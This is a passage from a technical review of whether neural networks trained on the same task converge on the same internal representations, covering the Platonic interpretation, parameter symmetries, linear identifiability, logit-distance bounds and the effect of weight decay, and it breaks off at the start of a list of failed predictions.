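Even perfect agreement between networks would not settle what their representations are about. *Reality and Practice* (2026) accepts both the evidence of convergence and the mathematics but argues that the Platonic interpretation does not follow. It points out that a similarity matrix contains only relations between data points, and that the PMI matrix summarises how often observations occur together. It instead offers a reading based on Wittgenstein's later philosophy, in which categories are useful compressions that arise from human practice, and networks converge on the current state of a practice that keeps changing.

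In the weather example, the similarity matrix stays the same if the two embeddings trade places, so that rain has +0.833 and clear weather −0.833. The matrix therefore shows how the vectors relate to each other but not which one stands for rain. A light switch that people leave alone 80% of the time would give the same matrix, although it has nothing to do with the weather.

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, distinguish five claims that they think Huh and colleagues conflate: that representations share a structure, that they share more of it over time, that the structure is accurate, that its accuracy is growing, and that it represents the fundamental structure of reality. They accept the first, reject the last and take no position on the others.

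One of Ramidi and Scharp's counterexamples is the dragon. The word for "dragon" lies close to the words for "serpent" and "monster" in both English and Portuguese embeddings, and they expect pictures of dragons to follow the same pattern. But dragons don't exist, so none of these representations can be about real ones. More generally, Ramidi and Scharp deny the derivation's assumption that all texts and images are observations of the world.

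Huh and colleagues have a partial answer, because they allow an "event" to be any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning. A dragon can be an event, because stories and pictures of dragons follow regular patterns. The derivation still holds, but the reality that the networks model includes whatever people write and draw. This preserves the claim about a shared statistical model, but not the stronger claim that networks represent the world independently of human culture.

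*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) raises a related problem from the philosophy of mind. Suppose an internal state occurs when a system sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in poor light. Jerry Fodor asked why we should say that the state represents dogs and is sometimes mistaken, when it could represent "dog or badly lit horse" and always be right. If two networks respond to dogs and horses in the same way, their representations align perfectly, but this alignment doesn't settle which of the two they represent.

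Landau and Keren suggest that what a state represents depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it, which researchers would have to investigate by tracing causes inside the network. In the weather example, if a decoder closed a window whenever it received −0.833, that would be a reason to say the value represents rain.

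## The case that one function allows many representations

A decoder can work with any representation that distinguishes the inputs it has to treat differently. By universal approximation, a large enough decoder can work with almost any encoder that preserves the information in its input. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect that networks computing the same function can represent their inputs differently.

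### What the theorem implies about decoders

This follows from the theorem in a few steps. Let K be a compact set of inputs, f a continuous target function, and h a continuous encoder that never gives two different inputs in K the same representation. Each representation z then comes from exactly one input, h⁻¹(z), so we can write the target as a function of the representation:

f(x) = g\*(h(x)), where g\*(z) = f(h⁻¹(z))

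The theorem applies to g\* if g\* is continuous and the set of representations, h(K), is compact. The set is compact because continuous maps send compact sets to compact sets. To see that g\* is continuous, suppose that the representations of some inputs x₁, x₂, … approach h(x) but the inputs themselves do not approach x. Since K is compact, some of these inputs must close in on a different point x′. Continuity then gives h(x′) = h(x), which contradicts the assumption about h. So nearby representations come from nearby inputs, and g\* is continuous. The version of the theorem by Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, which covers any compact set, now supplies a decoder network g with

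|g(h(x)) − f(x)| < ε for every x in K

*Non-Euclidean Universal Approximation* (2020) proves that applying a continuous encoder h to the inputs of a universal family keeps the family universal if and only if h never maps two different inputs to the same point. If h did, any decoder would give both inputs the same output, so it would be wrong by at least 0.5 on one of them when the target is 0 at one and 1 at the other. Even more encoders work for a single target, because they may map inputs with the same target output to the same point.

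Even a random encoder can preserve universality. A random square matrix is invertible with probability 1, and a strictly increasing activation function never maps two numbers to the same value, so a stack of such layers gives different inputs different outputs. *Non-Euclidean Universal Approximation* shows that random first layers, frozen before training, preserve universality with probability 1. It also shows that an encoder can output the input along with any other continuous features.

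The extra features can completely change the geometry. Suppose an encoder passes on a photograph's pixels and adds a number, the average brightness multiplied by a million. The photograph's nearest neighbours will then be the photographs with almost the same brightness. A decoder can still ignore that number and use the pixels to tell cats from trucks. With several added features, an encoder can place a finite set of photographs in practically any arrangement, and some decoder will still approximate the target.

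However, the decoder may have to be enormous. If the encoder shrinks the pixels by a factor of 1,000 to make room for other features, the decoder has to scale them back up, which also magnifies any errors.

### Weight changes that leave the function alone

Some changes to the representation need no larger decoder and cause no approximation error. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) defines a functional symmetry as a transformation of the weights that leaves the network's output unchanged for every input.

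Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, use a formula that makes the effect of each symmetry easy to see. Let vⱼ be the column of values that unit j takes on the m inputs. Then the similarity matrix is

K = v₁v₁ᵀ + v₂v₂ᵀ + … + v_N v_Nᵀ

Each of the N units contributes its own m × m table, and K is their sum.

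| Change | How the outgoing weights compensate | Effect on K |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the units | Reorder them to match | None |
| Flip the sign of a tanh unit | Flip their signs | None |
| Multiply a ReLU unit by c > 0 | Divide them by c | The unit's table grows by a factor of c² |
| Duplicate a unit | Split them between the two copies | The unit's table counts twice |
| Add a new unit | Set them to zero | K gains a new table |
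| Apply an invertible matrix to a layer without an activation function | Apply the inverse matrix | K changes, unless the matrix is a rotation or reflection |

The matrix in the last row would not generally work in a ReLU layer. ReLU outputs are never negative, so new incoming weights could not produce a rotated copy with negative values.

Rescaling alone can change which inputs are neighbours, as it did for networks A and B. Suppose three inputs have representations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the first input's nearest neighbour is the second. The map diag(4, 1/2) multiplies the first coordinate by 4 and the second by 1/2. The representations become (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 1), and the first input's nearest neighbour is now the third. If the original decoder computed 3u + v from a representation (u, v), a decoder that computes 0.75u + 2v from the rescaled representation gives the same outputs,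 0, 3 and 2.

ReLU networks also have a less obvious symmetry, which can change the representation even if the network has no spare units. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, the following holds for all x and y:

ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) + ReLU(−x − y) = ReLU(−x) + ReLU(−y) + ReLU(x + y)

Each side describes a network with three hidden units. For the inputs (1, 2) and (2, 1), the left network has the representations (1, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 0), while the right network has (0, 0, 3) for both. The right network's hidden units therefore don't distinguish the two inputs, as the left network's do, even though both networks give the same output for every input.

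Networks with tanh and similar activation functions have much less freedom. *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability* (2020) shows that symmetries of the activation function relate all such networks that compute a given function. In a tanh network with one hidden layer and no redundant units, the only changes that preserve the function are reordering the hidden units and flipping their signs. Neither affects the similarity matrix K, so two such networks with exactly the same function have the same K.

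In *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, Farrugia-Roberts (2023) explains that for many architectures, almost all weight settings have only simple equivalents of this kind. The exceptions have redundant units. But if a function needs only 10 tanh units and the network has 1,000, every weight setting that computes it exactly is an exception. Farrugia-Roberts proves that when most of the units are redundant, at most seven straight segments connect any two equivalent weight settings, and the function stays the same along the whole path.

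### All the best solutions of a linear network

It is rarely possible to describe every solution to a training problem, but Braun and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, did so for two-layer linear networks. These networks compute W₂W₁x, with no activation function, and the representation is W₁x. The hidden layer must have at least as many units as the network has inputs or outputs, whichever is smaller. The loss is then at its minimum exactly when

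W₂W₁Σ_xx = Σ_yx

where Σ_xx is the average of xxᵀ over the training examples and Σ_yx is the average of yxᵀ. This equation constrains only the product of the two weight matrices.

Braun and colleagues describe four regions of the set of solutions. The general solutions are all those with the lowest loss. The least-squares solutions also minimize the size of the overall map W₂W₁, measured as a sum of squares. The minimum representation-norm solutions instead minimize the combined size of the representations and the readout weights W₂, and the minimum weight-norm solutions minimize the combined size of all the weights.

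A network with two inputs, one hidden unit and one output is enough to show the difference. Its representation is ax₁ + cx₂, and its output is b times that. The only training example has input (3, 0) and target 6, so a perfect fit requires ab = 2. The weight c has no effect on this example. K has a single entry, 9a², the squared length of the representation.

| Solutions | Quantity minimized, given a perfect fit | Size of a | c | K |
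|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | None | Any except 0 | Any | Any positive number |
| Least-squares | (ab)² + (bc)² | Any except 0 | 0 | Any positive number |
| Minimum representation-norm | 9a² + b² | 0.82 | Any | 6 |
| Minimum weight-norm | a² + b² + c² | 1.41 | 0 | 18 |

The same pattern holds in larger networks. In the last two regions, the training data determine the similarity matrix, and the representation is unique up to a rotation or reflection. Braun and colleagues call these representations task-specific. The two regions generally have different matrices, so even these two sensible preferences can give different geometries for the same function. In the first two regions, the representations are almost arbitrary, and Braun and colleagues call them task-agnostic. They can include aspects of the input irrelevant to the task, as long as the readout cancels them.

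To show how much freedom this leaves, Braun and colleagues trained a network on 16 items, such as a pea, arranged in a hierarchy of categories. The network had to output each item's categories (a pea is alive, a plant and a vegetable, but not an animal). With 16 hidden units, the representations of the 16 items form a 16 × 16 grid of numbers. They found a perfect solution in which this grid is a picture of an elephant. Its similarity matrix has a clear structure that is unrelated to the hierarchy. In the minimum representation-norm solution, items closer together in the hierarchy have more similar representations. In the minimum weight-norm solution, the similarities between representations reflect both the hierarchy and the similarities between the inputs.

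Networks with the same representations can also compute different functions. In the three-point example above, replacing the readout 3u + v with u − v changes the outputs from 0, 3 and 2 to 0, 1 and −2 but leaves the representations unchanged. When Braun and colleagues used linear regression to predict one network's representation from another's, success depended more on the type of solution than on whether the networks computed the same function. Because task-agnostic representations preserved more directions of the input, they predicted other networks' representations well even when the functions differed.

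### Why weight noise constrains representations

Brains and artificial networks often seem to have representations that reflect the task, which needs explaining if nearly any representation will do. Braun and colleagues considered three possible advantages of such representations, and only one of them constrains the geometry of the representation.

Low generalization error, meaning good performance on new examples, does not. A test error depends only on the network's outputs, so all the ways of splitting the map W₂W₁ into two layers have the same error. Robustness to noise in the inputs does not either, for much the same reason. If every input coordinate receives independent noise of variance σ², the expected loss rises by

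(σ²/2) × ‖W₂W₁‖²

which again contains only the product. This favours least-squares solutions, and the elephant can be one of those. In the small example, input noise is a reason to set c to 0 but has no bearing on a.

Noise in the weights affects each layer separately. An error in the readout weights does more damage if the representation is large, and an error in the encoder does more damage if the readout weights are large. For suitably scaled noise, Braun and colleagues show that the expected loss grows with

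‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where X contains the training inputs as columns. This is the quantity that the minimum representation-norm solutions minimize, so robustness to weight noise fixes the similarity matrix.

In the small example, let r = 3a be the representation, so that a perfect fit requires rb = 6. Suppose that r and b each receive an independent error of variance s². The expected squared error of the output is then s²(r² + b²), plus a term that is the same for every solution. With r = 6 and b = 1, the first term is 37s². It is 20s² for the minimum weight-norm solution and 12s², the lowest possible value, for the minimum representation-norm solution.

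Braun and colleagues suggest that brains and artificial networks may share representations because both are under pressure to tolerate errors in their parameters. This is plausible for brains, whose synapses are noisy. Artificial networks usually run with fixed weights, so the pressure would have to come from training, for example through a penalty on large weights.

### Nonlinear networks

A linear network can only compute a linear function, so Braun and colleagues repeated some of their tests with ReLU networks trained on the MNIST digits. They started from a network with 1,024 hidden units whose similarity matrix clearly reflected the ten digit classes. They then optimized the weights until the representations of 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted digit for any training image.

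The outputs could still have changed even if the predicted labels stayed the same, so the elephants show only that networks with very different representations can predict the same labels. But Braun and colleagues also produced a similarity matrix unrelated to the task by making only changes that exactly preserve the function, such as duplicating units and adding units whose outgoing weights are zero.

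They tested the effect of noise on networks from eight random starts. Without noise, the altered networks had the same test error as the originals. Weight noise raised test error more in networks with rescaled, added or duplicated units than in the originals, although the increase was smaller with duplicated units because the copies' errors partly averaged out. Input noise raised test error only in networks with extra weights on directions that never vary in the training images, such as pixels that are always black. These results closely match the linear theory.

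XOR makes the separation between function and representation easy to calculate. Here are two networks with two ReLU units each:

First network: ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x)

Second network: ReLU(x + y) − 2 ReLU(x + y − 1)

| Input | Representation in the first | Representation in the second | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 01 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 10 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
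| 11 | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | 0 |

Both networks solve XOR, but they compute different functions. At x = y = 0.5, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 1. Their representations of the four inputs have a CKA of 0.04, while pairing the inputs at random would give 0.48 on average.

Suppose the first network gains copies of the second network's two units, with their incoming weights and biases multiplied by ten and their outgoing weights set to zero. The enlarged network still computes the same function as the first. Yet its CKA with the first is only 0.05, while its CKA with the second, which computes a different function, is above 0.999, because the added units dominate the similarity matrix.

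Theiss and colleagues found the same pattern starting from trained networks. They trained two-unit ReLU networks on XOR by gradient descent from random weights and got six different networks, which fell into two families whose similarity matrices were nearly uncorrelated with each other. By enlarging these networks, they produced some that computed the same function but had nearly uncorrelated matrices, and others that computed different functions but had highly correlated matrices. They prove that all the symmetries they consider add, duplicate or scale features in the representations, and that the representations can vary more as the number of spare units grows. Under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights again leaves only one similarity matrix, in which each feature is weighted by its contribution to the function.

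Anuragine and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Functional Equivalence and Geometric Diversity in Neural Network Approximations*, studied how much networks that approximate the same function can differ. They fitted networks with one or more hidden layers to a few elementary functions, with and without noise in the data, and found large groups of networks that were indistinguishable in function but had diverse geometry.

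The geometry in their study, however, is the shape of the loss around a weight setting. They measured it with the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. An eigenvalue near zero marks a direction in which the weights can move with hardly any effect on the loss. In the one-unit network with ab = 2 and a loss of ½(ab − 2)², the eigenvalues at a = b = √2 are 4 and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to increasing a and decreasing b by the same amount.

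Anuragine and Jagadeesan found that their networks consistently had a low effective rank, meaning that relatively few independent directions in weight space mattered. This is good evidence that many weight settings fit equally well, but weaker evidence that representations differ, because reordering the units, for instance, changes the weights without changing the similarity matrix.

### Solutions that training may never reach

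The obvious objection is that a solution can exist without training ever finding it. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis ignores how a network would reach a given solution, and they cite evidence that gradient descent tends to find solutions with small weights. If it always did, most of the freedom to vary representations would matter little in practice.

*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) supports this reply. It trained a series of recurrent networks on standard neuroscience tasks and penalized each new one if a linear map could predict its activity from that of the earlier networks. The resulting networks solved the tasks with different geometry and internal dynamics. For example, they did not use fixed points, which are states where a network's activity can settle. The tasks allowed these solutions, but finding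 them required a penalty that pushed networks away from the usual ones.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) goes further, arguing that minimal solutions to hard tasks must align strongly. It suggests that real networks may not be far from minimal, since language models keep improving as they grow, which would be surprising if much of their capacity were already redundant. The argument is reasonable for models still short of capacity, but less convincing for a network with 1,024 hidden units that classifies handwritten digits. The pair of three-unit ReLU networks also shows that representations can differ even when networks have no spare units.

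Other evidence suggests that practical search methods can reach different solutions. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compared networks that produce the same single image, some found by open-ended evolutionary search and others trained by stochastic gradient descent. Their internal representations differed greatly, and those of the gradient-trained networks were much less organized. This does not show that gradient descent alone would find both kinds of solution.

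*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) used gradient training throughout. It gave the same further training to both networks in each of 20 pairs, whose members had different training histories. In 16 pairs, the networks' accuracies matched within 10,000 updates, but their representations still differed measurably according to their histories. The matched networks also disagreed on about 3% of their predictions, so they had not learned exactly the same function.

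## Do similar outputs imply similar representations?

The argument that many different representations can produce the same outputs assumes that the decoder can be almost any function. In most classifiers and language models, however, the decoder's last step is an inner product. If two such models output exactly the same probabilities, their final representations usually match up to an invertible linear map. If the probabilities are only nearly the same, the final representations may be far from matching in this way.

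### When the probabilities are exactly equal

These models give each input x a vector f(x), its embedding, and each label y a vector g(y) with the same number of entries, M. The probability of label y is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / sum over all labels y′ of exp(f(x) · g(y′))

In a classifier, the labels are classes such as "cat" and "truck". In a language model, x is the text so far and the labels are the tokens that could come next. In both, f(x) is the representation in the last hidden layer. The inner product f(x) · g(y) is the logit of y.

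Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that these models are linearly identifiable, which means that their outputs determine their embeddings up to an invertible linear map. The proof takes only a few lines. Dividing the probabilities of two labels a and b cancels the denominator, and taking logarithms leaves

log [p(a | x) / p(b | x)] = (g(a) − g(b)) · f(x)

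If two models have the same probabilities, the left side is the same for both. Choose M pairs of labels and make the differences g(a) − g(b) the columns of a matrix L for the first model and L′ for the second. Then, for every input,

L′ᵀ f′(x) = Lᵀ f(x)

If both matrices are invertible, f′(x) = A f(x), where A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ is the same for every input.

Suppose there are three labels and M = 2, and the two differences are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first model but (2, 0) and (0, 0.5) in the second. An input whose log-ratios are 2 and −1 must have the embedding (2, −1) in the first model and (1, −2) in the second. Going from the first model to the second halves every embedding's first coordinate and doubles its second. This rescaling can change which inputs are nearest neighbours, so identical probabilities do not guarantee a high mKNN.

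The requirement that L and L′ be invertible is called the diversity condition. The differences between label vectors must span all M dimensions, which takes at least M + 1 labels. *All or None* (2024) gives an example that violates this condition, using the label vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). All their differences lie along the second axis, so the first coordinate of an embedding adds the same amount to every logit and cancels out. Adding a wave to that coordinate leaves every probability unchanged, but no linear map connects the old embeddings to the new ones.

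Language models have more labels than the condition requires. The smallest version of GPT-2, for example, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and embeddings with 768 entries. A classifier with ten classes can meet the condition only if its last hidden layer has at most nine units, and most image classifiers have hundreds of units in that layer.

The two models must have the same labels and the same M, but their architectures can differ. Within this family, the function a model computes largely determines its final representation, regardless of its earlier layers.

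Roeder and colleagues tested how closely trained networks approach this ideal using the mean canonical correlation. This measure pairs directions in two sets of embeddings so that the coordinates along them correlate as strongly as possible, and averages the correlations. It is 1 if an invertible linear map connects the sets and 0 if they are uncorrelated. For pairs of contrastive image networks, it rose with the amount of training data and with layer width, which ranged from 64 to 8,192 units. Among four sizes of GPT-2, the last layers correlated much more strongly than three earlier layers did.

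The match is still approximate in practice. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) compared two copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, trained separately on the same data. The best linear map from one copy's representations to the other's left an average error of 13% of the diameter of the cloud of representations, and the best rigid map with rescaling left 15%.

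### When the probabilities are only close

Independently trained models almost never produce identical probabilities, and universal approximation promises only closeness. A common measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average over inputs of

sum over y of p(y | x) log [p(y | x) / p′(y | x)]

The KL divergence between two models is zero only if they agree. The usual training loss for these models, the cross-entropy, equals the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's, plus a constant.

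*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* proves that the KL divergence between two models can be as small as desired while their embeddings remain far from linearly related. The proof starts from a model in which the embeddings of each class form a cluster around that class's label vector. A second model permutes the label vectors and moves each cluster with its label vector. Each input's embedding keeps its length and its angle to its own label vector, so both models assign the highest probability to the same label. Lengthening all the label vectors pushes that probability toward 1 in both models, which shrinks the KL divergence between them.

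An example with four labels shows this. In the first model, the label vector for "cat" points east, "dog" north, "car" west and "truck" south. The second model swaps the directions of "dog" and "car". In both models, every label vector has length ρ, and every embedding has length 1 and points in the same direction as its label vector. No linear map turns the first model's embeddings into the second's, because linear maps keep opposite vectors opposite, and the cat and car embeddings are opposite in the first model but at right angles in the second.

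For a photograph of a cat, both models give "cat" a logit of ρ. The first gives "dog" a logit of 0 and "car" −ρ, while the second does the reverse. The KL divergence works out as

ρ(1 − e^(−ρ)) / (e^ρ + 2 + e^(−ρ))

The KL divergence is 0.13 for ρ = 3 and 0.00045 for ρ = 10, although the embeddings have not changed. At ρ = 10, the probability that the photograph shows a dog is about 0.000045 in the first model and 0.000000002 in the second. These probabilities differ by a factor of 22,000, but the KL divergence weights each label by its probability, so the disagreement adds little to the total.

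*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* reports a simulation with two-dimensional embeddings in which a permutation removes almost all linear similarity. The third column gives a different distance between the models' outputs, explained below.

| Length of label vectors | KL divergence | Log-likelihood variance distance | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
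| 3 | 0.8866 | 1.3176 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 1.3169 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 1.3171 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 1.3178 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 1.3175 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 1.3172 | 0.0010 |

The same construction shows that two classifiers with near-zero training loss can have very different embeddings. If every input has only one correct label, both models' losses approach zero as the label vectors grow.

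Linear similarity may be the wrong criterion here. If each cluster rotates as a whole, the distances within it stay the same, so most inputs keep their nearest neighbours. mKNN with a small k can then be close to 1 while the mean canonical correlation is close to 0. But a small KL divergence does not guarantee shared neighbours either. With three or more dimensions, an embedding can rotate around its label vector without changing its length or its angle to that vector. The theorem allows each input in a cluster to rotate by a different amount, which would change the nearest neighbours too.

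### Two image classifiers with the same loss

The construction shows what is possible, but training might never produce anything like it. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* tests this with classifiers trained from ten random seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The embeddings had only two dimensions, so the clusters lay around the origin like slices of a pie.

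Automobiles were next to trucks, and cats next to dogs, in all ten runs. Airplanes and birds were neighbours in only five, and in four others the frogs lay between them. In the earlier example of two networks with nearly equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18), the trucks lay between automobiles and ships in the first network and between automobiles and horses in the second. The mean canonical correlation between the two networks was only 0.55. Classes that look alike apparently have to be close together, while the others can go in several places without raising the loss much.

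This pair is good evidence that equal losses do not imply similar embeddings, but not evidence about models with nearly equal outputs, because the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, more than in any row of the table above. Neither network was close to perfect, since a loss of 1.18 means the correct label typically had a probability of only about 0.31. Two dimensions are also unusually few. Each cluster has only two neighbours, so training has to settle on one of several arrangements, which might not be necessary with a wider layer.

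### Why log-probabilities matter

The proof of linear identifiability uses logarithms of probabilities, so a useful distance should compare those. The log-likelihood variance distance does this. Fix a reference label y₀, and let s(y) be the standard deviation across inputs of log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) in the first model, and s′(y) the same for the second. The main term is the largest value, over labels y, of the standard deviation across inputs of

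log p(y | x) / s(y) − log p′(y | x) / s′(y)

Similar terms cover the reference label and swap the roles of inputs and labels, and two terms with a tiny weight compare the standard deviations themselves. The distance is the largest of these terms. Lengthening the label vectors multiplies every log-ratio by the same factor, but dividing by s(y) cancels it, so the distance stays near 1.32 in the table while the KL divergence falls sharply.

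If this distance is at most ε, then under some technical conditions the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε. The dissimilarity accounts for both the embeddings and the label vectors. It ranges from 0 to 1, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 in two dimensions and about 0.00065 in 768. The CIFAR-10 pair had a distance of about 1.55, which gives an uninformative bound of about 6.2.

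In the synthetic experiment that supports the Capacity Hypothesis, wider networks had both closer outputs and more similar representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* trained small networks to sort points in the plane into 4, 6, 10 or 18 classes, with 20 seeds for each width from 16 to 256 units, and kept only networks with more than 90% accuracy. The task was very simple, and the theorem does not explain why width should bring the log-probabilities closer together.

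A follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, uses a simpler measure. Shift each model's logits so that they sum to zero for every input, and let d² be the average squared distance between the two models' lists of logits. Then

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (Mμ)

where μ is the variance of the first model's logits in the weakest of their M directions. In the four-label example, d rises from 4.2 to 14.1 as ρ goes from 3 to 10, while the KL divergence falls almost to zero. There d² = 2ρ² and μ = ρ², so the bound is 0 for every ρ. The actual mean canonical correlation is 0.5.

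A small KL divergence does limit d if no label's probability ever falls below some floor τ. Nielsen and colleagues prove that, for τ below 1/3,

d² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL divergence

With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, which makes the factor at least 23 million. Guaranteeing d² ≤ 1 would then require a KL divergence of about 0.00000004 or less. A better proof would not improve the bound much, because its dependence on 1/τ is the best possible apart from logarithmic terms.

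Nielsen and colleagues also tested the two measures as training objectives for distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. They trained some students to minimize the KL divergence from the teacher and others to minimize the squared difference in logits.

| Data | Student's objective | Accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
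| Synthetic, 7 classes | KL divergence | 99.9% | 0.58 |
| Synthetic, 7 classes | Logits | 99.9% | 0.999 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | KL divergence | 48.0% | 0.52 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | Logits | 49.3% | 0.76 |
| Birds, 33 classes | KL divergence | 93% | 0.42 |
| Birds, 33 classes | Logits | 92% | 0.99 |

A linear classifier predicted attributes such as crest colour with 92% accuracy from the bird teacher's embeddings, 72% from those of students that matched logits, and only 6% from those of students that minimized KL divergence. Guessing would give 3%.

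On the synthetic and bird data, however, the students that matched logits also reached a lower KL divergence than the students trained to minimize it. Part of the gap may therefore come from how well each objective trains, rather than from a small KL divergence allowing dissimilar representations. The students were also trained to copy a teacher, so their similarity to it doesn't show that independently trained networks converge.

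### What universal approximation can guarantee

Whether universal approximation helps depends on which function the networks approximate. Suppose two networks each approximate the true probabilities to within 0.001. If the true probability of some label is 0.001, one network may output 0.0019 and the other 0.0001. Their log-probabilities then differ by log 19, or about 2.9.

Suppose instead that the target is the log-probabilities. These are continuous if the probabilities are continuous and never zero, so the theorems apply to them on a compact set. If two networks' logits are both within ε of the same target for every input and label, they are within 2ε of each other, and with k labels d² is at most 4kε². Good approximation therefore does imply similar final representations in this case. For example, with three labels, M = 2, μ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the mean canonical correlation must be at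 least 0.9994.

This argument holds only if the embedding has enough entries. With M entries, the logits can vary in only M directions, so a model with M = 768 and 50,000 tokens cannot approximate every set of log-probabilities, however large its other layers are. Training must also find such an approximation. Cross-entropy gives little weight to very unlikely labels, so a network can have an excellent loss even if its log-probabilities are far from the target's.

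### Earlier layers

All these guarantees concern the final embeddings and the label vectors. Earlier layers feed into a nonlinear decoder, and whether such layers are identifiable is still largely an open problem.

*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) gives conditions under which generic ReLU networks with exactly the same function differ only in the order and positive scaling of their hidden units. The result excludes special cases such as the pair of three-unit networks above, and it again requires the two functions to be exactly equal.

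Nelson and colleagues prove an approximate result for inner layers. Suppose that all the best solutions to a training problem compute the same function, and that the decoder changes small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. Then the representations in any two of these solutions agree up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error proportional to √(2L + L²). Intuitively, if the decoder preserves distances, the representation must have the same geometry as the outputs, and both solutions have the same outputs. In pairs of small autoencoders trained on handwritten digits, representations agreed more closely when the decoders distorted distances less.

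The condition is difficult to test, and some layers clearly violate it. If a middle layer represents two photographs of cats differently but the network gives them the same output, the decoder has shrunk the distance between them to zero. Even L = 0.01 gives √(2L + L²) ≈ 0.14, which must then be multiplied by the constants in the theorem.

Networks trained with cross-entropy often have representations that are more linearly similar than the guarantees based on KL divergence can explain. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that the similarity may come from something else, such as the early phase of training.

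## Does training select the same representation each time?

Many representations can compute the same function, and only some training procedures select the same one in every run. In linear networks, weight decay makes runs on the same kind of data learn the same representation, and the noise in stochastic gradient descent can too. The effect of weight decay also appears in image classifiers, but most of the other results come from linear networks or from small networks that draw a single picture.

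### What remains of the random start

Shi and colleagues studied repeated training in a linear autoencoder, which tries to reproduce its input x as WEx, where E is the encoder matrix and W the decoder matrix. As in other linear networks, the loss alone does not settle the distances between representations. They proved that gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps, keeps the matrix

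C = EEᵀ − WᵀW

at its starting value throughout training. The data determine the product WE, and C determines how much the encoder stretches each direction. If λ is an eigenvalue of the starting C, the corresponding squared stretch is

(λ + √(λ² + 4)) / 2

In a small example, a network has two inputs and two hidden units, and each hidden unit is connected to only one input and the matching output. A unit with encoder slope a and decoder slope b reproduces its input if ab = 1. If it starts with a = 1.25 and b = 0.25, then λ = a² − b² = 1.5, and training ends at a² = 2. If the starting slopes are swapped, then λ = −1.5, and training ends at a² = 0.5. In run 1, the first unit starts with a = 1.25 and b = 0.25, and the second starts with a = 0.25 and b = 1.25. In run 2, the two units trade starting slopes.

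| Run | Squared distance from (0, 0) to (1, 0) | Squared distance from (0, 0) to (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Run 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Either run with slight weight decay | about 1 | about 1 |

Runs 1 and 2 both reproduce every input perfectly, but the point nearest to (0, 0) differs between them. If the inputs vary equally and independently in the two directions, the CKA between the runs is only 0.47. More examples would not remove this difference, because they constrain only the product ab.

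Weight decay works because it steadily shrinks a² − b² towards zero, which leaves the two slopes almost equal. Tied weights, where the decoder is the transpose of the encoder, make the difference zero from the start. Small starting weights make it nearly zero, which fits van Rossem and Saxe's finding that such weights reduce the influence of the seed.

Shi and colleagues tested this by training many autoencoders, each on its own sample, and comparing pairs of runs by nearest neighbours, rescaled distances and CKA, with tolerances chosen in advance. They counted agreement as reliable only if they could be 95% confident that more than 90% of pairs agreed. Without weight decay or tied weights, and with ordinary starting weights, 0 of 48 pairs agreed on any of the three measures at any finite sample size, and 0 of 500 agreed in the limit of unlimited data. With weight decay, tied weights or small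 starting weights, agreement was reliable with 4,096 or more examples.

The theory also predicted the size of the effect. Without weight decay, the encoder's largest and smallest squared stretches typically differed by a factor of 4.66, close to the predicted 4.67. With weight decay, the factor was 1.033, as predicted. One prediction failed. The average disagreement at 65,536 examples was outside the expected range around its value for unlimited data.

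At these larger sample sizes, weighted sums of the representation could reliably extract the same information across runs, whichever training procedure was used. The representations were therefore the same up to an invertible linear map, and only their geometry depended on the initialization.

### The same test in image classifiers

Ordinary training takes larger steps and often uses momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Both can change C. To see what happens then, Shi and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-5m, a set of millions of computer-generated images in the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They compared the classifiers' nine-number representations just before the final linear layer.

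With weight decay and 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on distances and nearest neighbours. This is good evidence that weight decay can have the same effect in a nonlinear network, although the result covers only a layer with a linear decoder.

The random start also had a measurable effect. When Shi and colleagues trained the linear part of the network with a close approximation to gradient flow, its starting imbalance increased the disagreement in distances. With momentum, the increase was about five times as large. Momentum can therefore create differences between runs as well as remove them.

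Several predictions failed:

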